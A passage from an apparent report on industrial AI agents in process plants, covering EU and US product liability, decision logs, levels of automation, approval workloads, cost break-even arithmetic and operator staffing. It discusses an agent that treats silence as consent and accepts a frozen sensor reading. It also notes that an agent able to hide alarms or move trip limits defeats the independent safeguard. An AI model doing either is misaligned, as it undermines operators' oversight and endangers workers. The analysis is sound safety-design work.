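A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's introduction states that manufacturers must expect some misuse, including a machine user's lapse of concentration, and that a warning does not make a defective product safe. An agent that treats silence as consent and accepts a frozen reading looks vulnerable on both counts, though the vendor might argue that its software worked as designed and that the sensor was at fault. The model's developer has a better defence, because the model made a reasonable proposal from the data it received.

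Manufacturers who design a product that can develop unexpected harmful behaviour also remain liable for that behaviour. For compensation, this closes much of Matthias's responsibility gap. Manufacturers can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence would be hard to use when a stuck sensor led to the harm, because engineers have known about this fault for decades.

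The operator's inaction would not reduce the vendor's liability. The directive allows a reduction for the injured person's own fault, but not for a third party's act or omission. Here the operator is the third party, and the injured worker on the floor below had no part in the approval.

### How would the worker prove it?

Someone in hospital has no access to the agent's code or logs. The European Parliament and Council therefore made proof easier in several ways:

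1. If the worker presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form.
2. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. The court presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned. Missing equipment for logs that the law requires counts as breaking such a rule.
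4. If the case is still too complex to prove in the ordinary way, the worker only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The worker does not have to explain how the AI works.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The first step also has a weakness, because it applies only to defendants. If the worker sues the vendor but the factory holds the logs, national law decides whether the factory must hand them over.

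These rules cover products that go on the market, or into first use, from 9 December 2026. An agent sold earlier stays under the 1985 directive unless it is substantially modified, which can happen through a software update or the AI's continued learning.

A directive generally binds companies only once a country has put it into national law, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, three countries had finished and five had made no known progress, according to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's new law takes effect on time, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's parliament had not received a government bill by 4 December.

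### The directive that never passed

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence, and under certain conditions it would have presumed that the fault caused the harm. This might have helped the factory worker sue the integrator for choosing 20 seconds. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (*Anatomy of a Fall*, Verfassungsblog, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October.

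Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn AI liability rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens called the withdrawal a mistake. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates companies and does not give an injured worker a right to compensation. A better argument against a new law is that the product liability directive already covers most physical injuries from defective AI, though it does not cover services such as the integrator's.

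### Claims in the United States

The US has no equivalent of the EU directive. State law governs most product liability, and courts have disagreed about whether software on its own is a product. Workers' compensation usually pays injured employees without proof of fault. In return, they usually cannot sue their employer for negligence, but they can still sue the equipment maker.

Published judgments on an AI agent that injured someone in a factory are hard to find, but a lawsuit over a conventional robot suggests how a case against several companies might look. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, was helping to take apart a robot at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, when its arm struck him. Rohrlich (2025) reports in *Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million* that it knocked him unconscious. According to Carscoops' *Worker Says Tesla Robot Knocked Him Out*, the lawsuit alleges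 that Tesla failed to make sure the robot was secured and without power, and that Fanuc, the robot's maker, designed it negligently and gave poor instructions. Hinterdobler's lawyers also say that Tesla refused to provide video of the accident. These are early allegations, and neither company had formally responded when the article appeared.

### Contracts and insurance

The companies can agree among themselves who ends up paying. For instance, the factory's contract with the vendor might require the factory to reimburse the vendor for compensation paid for harm caused by a faulty sensor. Under the EU directive, however, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the injured worker. If several manufacturers are liable, the worker can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can then divide it among themselves.

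Contracts matter more for the factory's own losses. If the overflow also ruins €200,000 of machinery and stops production for a day, the directive covers neither, because it excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used only for work. Suppliers have an interest in making the customer bear such losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan already does this in its terms for AI agents.

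Reed Smith advises companies to specify in their contracts who must supply safety updates and who can obtain the information needed to defend a claim. It also recommends checking insurance policies for exclusions, since a policy written for machinery may not cover software. Published terms for insuring industrial agents are scarce, so a company should ask its insurer in writing whether an agent is covered before connecting it.

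### What the log should contain

Whatever the law, nobody can sort out the 03:10 accident without records. The list below starts from the decision log that Vyas and colleagues propose and adds the people and accounts involved:

| Record | Entry for 03:10 | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own account, allowed to write only to this setpoint | That software, not a person, made the change |
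| Inputs | Level at 60% since midnight | The frozen reading was there to see |
| Retrieved context | Cleaning schedule, no maintenance records | The agent had no information about the sensor's history |
| Model version | Exact version and settings | Whether a recent update had changed its behaviour |
| Validator's verdict | Accepted, within range | Nothing tested whether the reading was plausible |
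| Action | Setpoint changed to 80% at 03:10:20 | When the inlet began to open |
| Who could intervene | One operator, 20 seconds, another alarm active | Whether the operator had a real chance to object |

An agent should have its own identity because, if it used the operator's login, the system would record the operator as having raised the setpoint, and an innocent person could be blamed. CISA and its partners also recommend separate identities for security reasons. Kuntz adds that each agent should have a named owner. That person should have the power to switch the agent off or change its limits. Otherwise, they too could be blamed for harm they could not prevent.

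The factory should also keep the log until an injured person can no longer sue, because the log may be its best defence. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires certain safety records to be kept for one year, but an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

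Even a complete log would contain the 60% that the agent received, not the 70% actually in the tank. It would show that the proposal was on the screen for 20 seconds, but not whether the operator read it.

Even if the model had given a reason for choosing 80%, investigators could not rely on it to explain the choice. They could run the same prompt 100 times on the same version, which would not show what happened inside the network but could help locate the fault. If 95 runs proposed a large increase, the fault probably lay in the agent's design or inputs. If only two did, the agent had produced a rare bad output that the factory's checks should have caught.

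The log also begins too late to show the choice of 20 seconds, the decision to do without a shut-off valve or the night staffing. The reasons for these would appear only in design reviews, change approvals and emails, if anyone wrote them down.

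## How should a plant choose which decisions to hand over?

The factory with the caustic tank let the agent choose the level, gave the operator 20 seconds to object and left the other lines to people. These were separate choices, and a plant can make them for each decision instead of choosing once between software and staff.

### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the best-known way to choose which decisions to hand over. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

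They used a ten-level scale for decisions. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, which is how the caustic tank worked. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without consulting or informing anyone.

| Case | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
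|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam warnings at Port Arthur | Software | Software | Operator | Operator |
| Yokkaichi, six-month review | Software | Software | Software proposes, operator approves | Operator |
| Yokkaichi since January 2022 | Software | Software | Software, within limits | Software |
| Caustic tank | Software | Software | Software, unless the operator objects in 20 seconds | Software |

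Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a proposed design first by how it affects people's mental workload and situation awareness, and by whether it makes them complacent or causes them to lose skills. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

Experiments give some support for treating the stages separately. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people running a simulated control task benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only in normal conditions. When the automation failed, those who had left the actions to the computer recovered less well. Having the person and the computer work out the options together gave worse results than having either do it alone, so sharing a decision is not necessarily a safe compromise.

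A control room is more complicated than a laboratory task. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with another researcher that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four stages are a good checklist for designers, but a plant still has to watch its own operators use the resulting system.

### One level for a whole plant

Industry more often grades the whole plant. Yokogawa's *IA2IA, what it means* sets out a typical scale:

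| Level | What people do |
|---|---|
| 0–1: manual or semi-automated | Carry out many operations by hand |
| 2: automated | Oversee the plant and deal with anything abnormal |
| 3: semi-autonomous | Coordinate ordinary automation and some components that learn and adapt |
| 4: autonomous orchestration | Do the tasks that software does not yet cover, and take control when conditions leave the agreed range |
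| 5: autonomous operations | Nothing |

The column at Yokkaichi fits level 3. The scale helps a company plan its investment, but a plant at level 3 could have handed over two valves or its alarm system, which carry very different risks. The scale also makes level 5 look like the goal, although Yokogawa calls it "highly idealized". Under the four-stage scheme, a plant could sensibly automate all its analysis and leave a particular decision to people permanently.

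Single grades are also hard to compare. *Energy & chemicals sector ramps up autonomy by 2030* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of 400 executives by Schneider Electric, which sells automation. On average, the executives put their companies at 70% autonomy and expected 80% by 2030. But Konings, a marketing director at Yokogawa, writes that most process companies are at or below the "Automated" level (level 2).

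Both could be right if they mean different things. Xia cites an IEC definition of the degree of automation as the share of a system's functions that run automatically. If a plant has 100 functions and PID loops perform 70 of them, it is 70% automated without any AI. The definition counts a flow loop the same as the decision to stop the plant.

Other scales grade the agent's ability. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) has five levels, from assistants for human operators to agents that improve their own skills. A plant should not necessarily use all of an agent's ability, so *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from a large company, gives each agent one grade for what it can do and another for what it may do. An agent that can write PLC programs, for example, may have permission to change only one setpoint. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025)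 also treats autonomy as a design choice, and defines it by whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

### Can an operator approve every move?

Approving an agent's moves looks like the safest role for an operator, and it works for a single slow task, but the number of requests grows with the number of tasks. A task that needs a move every 15 minutes, like the column at Yokkaichi, produces four approval requests an hour. Twenty such tasks produce 80, or one every 45 seconds.

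In the study that Reising and Montgomery described, each alarm took 49 seconds. If a request takes as long, 80 requests an hour would require 65 minutes of work. With the same 80% limit on workload, one person could approve the moves for at most 14 tasks and do no other work.

If operators spent 10 seconds on each request, the 80 requests would take only about 13 minutes an hour, but 10 seconds is only enough time to read a number and glance at one trend. A 12-hour shift brings 960 requests. If 0.2% of them are wrong, the operator has about two to catch. Mackworth's volunteers missed many signals that came far more often than that.

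Operators can approve limits instead of individual moves. If moves inside an agreed range go straight to the plant, and only one in twenty falls outside it and waits for an answer, the twenty tasks produce four requests an hour again. BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026) gives a similar rule from Russ Ford of Honeywell, under which an agent might update a logbook unaided but need explicit authorisation to change a critical process.

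This approach has two weaknesses. A range alone would not have stopped the 80% setpoint on the caustic tank, because that setpoint was inside the range. And in an upset, all twenty tasks may leave their ranges at once, which would add many requests to the many alarms operators already face. An unanswered request should therefore leave the plant as it is or start the fallback, and should never count as consent.

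### An illustrative comparison of costs

If nobody can check every move, a plant has to compare the mistakes the agent would make with those people make now. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works.

An operator makes 2,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong, at a cost of €5,000 each. The 40 mistakes cost €200,000. An agent gets 0.2% wrong, so its four mistakes cost €20,000. But the agent may also add a small chance of an accident that costs €100 million. The yearly chance at which the two cost the same is:

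p = N × (h − a) × c / A

N is the number of decisions, h and a are the error rates of the human and the agent, c is the cost of an ordinary mistake and A is the cost of the accident. Here p = 2,000 × 0.018 × €5,000 / €100 million = 0.0018, or 0.18% a year, which is one extra accident in about 560 years.

No company can measure that by running the agent for a few years. By the formula for clean records, it would take about 3/p accident-free years. Changing the assumptions moves the answer a good deal:

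| Assumption | Yearly saving | Break-even chance per year | Accident-free years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | €180,000 | 0.18% | 1,700 |
| An ordinary mistake costs €500 | €18,000 | 0.018% | 17,000 |
| Better screens halve the operator's mistakes | €80,000 | 0.08% | 3,800 |
| The agent costs €120,000 a year to run | €60,000 | 0.06% | 5,000 |
| The worst accident costs €1 million | €180,000 | 18% | 17 |

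In the last row, seventeen similar units could provide the evidence in a year. An agent whose worst mistake ruins a product is therefore much easier to justify than one whose worst mistake destroys the plant, even if both save the same amount.

Operators also cause rare disasters, and p covers only the accidents that the agent adds. If the agent prevented more overflows like those at Toledo and Texas City than it caused, it would be better on both counts.

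A plant should also not treat the break-even chance as a permitted level of danger, because the company would keep the savings while workers and neighbours would suffer much of the harm.

### What changes the result?

A separate safeguard does the most to reduce the evidence a plant needs before handing over a decision. Suppose a safety system that the agent cannot influence fails one time in a hundred. The agent can then cause a dangerous upset 0.18 times a year, or once in five and a half years, before it reaches the break-even point. Seventeen unit-years without an upset would support the claim that the agent's rate is no higher than this. If the agent can also hide the alarm or move the trip limit, the safeguard is no longer independent and the plant again needs centuries of evidence.

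The validator may account for the whole improvement. The agent might propose a wrong move 2% of the time, as often as the operator, with the validator catching nine out of ten. That would explain the 0.2%. But engineers could put the same validator on the operator's commands, which would also cut the operator's losses to €20,000. The plant would then get the same improvement without an agent.

A mistake costs less if somebody can undo it quickly. Suppose an operator's mistake costs €5,000 because it spoils 15 minutes of product before the operator corrects the setting at the next move. An agent that misreads a sensor may repeat its mistake at every move. If nobody notices for an eight-hour shift, one mistake costs €160,000 and four cost €640,000. That is more than three times the €200,000 the operator would lose, although the agent is wrong a tenth as often. A setpoint that somebody can reset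 within minutes is a better candidate for handing over than a valve that sends one product into a tank of another.

The time available limits who can take a decision. If a danger develops in one minute, an agent that needs two minutes is too slow, so fixed logic has to act. If the operator has an hour, advice is usually enough, and letting the agent act directly, in closed loop, saves little beyond the operator's time. Closed loop is most useful between these extremes, on tasks that involve too many moves for a person to consider each one but leave enough time for fixed checks to catch a bad one.

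Handing over decisions also erodes the operator's skill. Suppose the agent hands back 20 difficult decisions a year, and a mistake in one of them costs €50,000. If an operator in practice gets 2% wrong and one out of practice gets 20% wrong, the extra loss is 20 × 0.18 × €50,000, or €180,000 a year, which cancels the agent's entire saving. Regular manual shifts to keep operators in practice also cost money, but in this example they would be worth a large part of that sum.

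### Advice, closed loop or neither?

People who work with these systems disagree about how much to let AI decide. HighByte, which makes software that connects factory data, works with the drug company Bayer and the eye-care company Alcon. It believes that for now AI should assist and humans should decide, according to *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an IIoT World article that HighByte sponsored. HighByte's product has a setting for full autonomy, but its chief technology officer, Aron Semle, said, "I don't think we're totally ready for it."

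HighByte's reason for keeping a person is that a language model asked the same question a thousand times will give at least one different answer, which is probably wrong. This argument is weak by itself, because one in a thousand is a twentieth of the operator's error rate in the example, but it is stronger in drug manufacturing, where the rules are especially strict. HighByte's agent mostly proposes changes to data connections, and Bayer's fetches production reports that used to require a trip into the clean room. Such work can wait for a person's review without causing an overflow, so keeping the person does little harm.

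Chevron has chosen to use AI only for advice in a job with more time pressure. Digital Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI assisted solutions for refining processes* describes software that draws on past responses that worked, as the alarm guidance at Port Arthur does, and leaves the operator to act.

Vendors and some plant owners want to go further. Ford argues that AI should earn authority in steps, and that it may soon be able to take on more responsibility than companies will give it. Honeywell sells such systems, but Ford sets strict conditions. He says in BizTech that fixed rules must constrain any action on the plant, and that people should still handle emergencies, safety-critical decisions and new situations for which past data give too little context. Borouge, which hosted Honeywell's closed-loop pilot, hopes for savings but also has another motive. PROCESS Worldwide's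 *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* links the project to the ambition of Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, to become the world's most AI-enabled energy company.

Ford lists routine start-ups, shutdowns, shift handovers and responses to weather among the good candidates for agents. Repetitive work with clear procedures is easy to test, but it is also what conventional automation does best. Isaksson and Gamer, in *Autonomous systems*, describe a "one button start-up" that their employer, ABB, built for a Norwegian gas field. It saves about 5,000 clicks and up to 10 hours per start-up, which they credit to the knowledge that supplier and customer had gained over years of running platforms. Start-ups can also be risky, as Texas City showed.

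Engineers who want agents only where conventional control falls short can cite that project, along with Skogestad's simple linked loops, the Romanian refinery's alarm clean-up and the nine-rule script that matched the language models in Alhazmi's tests. A plant that takes this approach could spend years perfecting fixed rules for upsets that never happen the same way twice. But the approach makes sense as a first step, because a plant that has already fixed its alarms and added the obvious interlocks can measure what an agent adds.

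Krans and Idzikowski would start by handing over decisions in narrow processes where errors do limited damage. They expect people to keep overseeing hazardous processes however well the agent performs. Their reason is that a model that works in normal conditions can fail at physical extremes.

Research so far fits the cautious positions better. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 publications on agents built on language models and similar AI. Helping users made up 31% of the purposes counted, and control 10%. Only eight publications described systems in or close to operational use, though the true number of such systems could be higher because companies may keep them secret. Also, only 19 of the 88 publications concerned production and manufacturing control.

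### Staffing and operators' jobs

Companies give a shortage of operators as one of their main reasons for wanting agents. Honeywell presents its product as a way to make up for retirements and missing skills. In a Schneider Electric survey, 52% of executives expected worse talent shortages if they delayed autonomy, though more of them (59%) expected higher operating costs.

Official US projections show a steady need for recruits but no collapse in the number of jobs:

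| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Projected jobs in 2034 | Openings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery operators and related jobs | 34,900 | 34,000 | 3,200 |
| Power plant operators | 31,600 | 28,000 | 2,500 |

The refinery figures come from O*NET OnLine's *Louisiana Employment Trends* and the power plant figures from its *National Employment Trends*. As people retire or move to other work, refineries would have to fill 32,000 openings over ten years, almost as many as there are refinery jobs now. A large share of operators in 2034 could therefore be people who learned the job after agents arrived and have less manual experience than their predecessors. The figures don't prove there will be a shortage, since refineries may find enough applicants.

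Workers have reason to suspect that companies want fewer of them. Before national wage talks in early 2026, the United Steelworkers union said it would bargain over AI so that it would not "displace or diminish" its members or their jobs, according to OPIS's *US Refineries, Union to Begin Contract Talks in January*. Standards for using AI in the plants became a sticking point, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Devdiscourse's *Union extends talks with Marathon, averting strike at refineries*. The agreement raised pay by 15% over four years and covered 30,000 workers. The terms reported in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Union agrees to U.S. refineries contract, averting nationwide strike* (2026) concern pay and do not mention AI, though local talks could still address it.

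The same article puts an inside operator's average pay at about $50 an hour. A position that a refinery staffs day and night therefore costs $438,000 a year in wages alone, more than twice what the agent in the example saved by making fewer mistakes. A manager who cut the position could roughly triple the agent's yearly saving.

That saving would come from removing an operator on whom the safety calculations may depend. If the remaining operator watches two columns and misses two alarms in ten instead of one, the accidents that responding to those alarms is meant to prevent become twice as likely. The plant could keep the position and use the freed hours for manual practice and for checking the agent, but it would have to justify the agent by its better decisions alone.

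Some jobs are worth removing because they put people in danger. Isaksson and Gamer describe a robot that places explosives in an underground mine, and plans for a North Sea platform with nobody on board. An overflow or a fire at such a site could still destroy the equipment, but would be much less likely to kill anyone.
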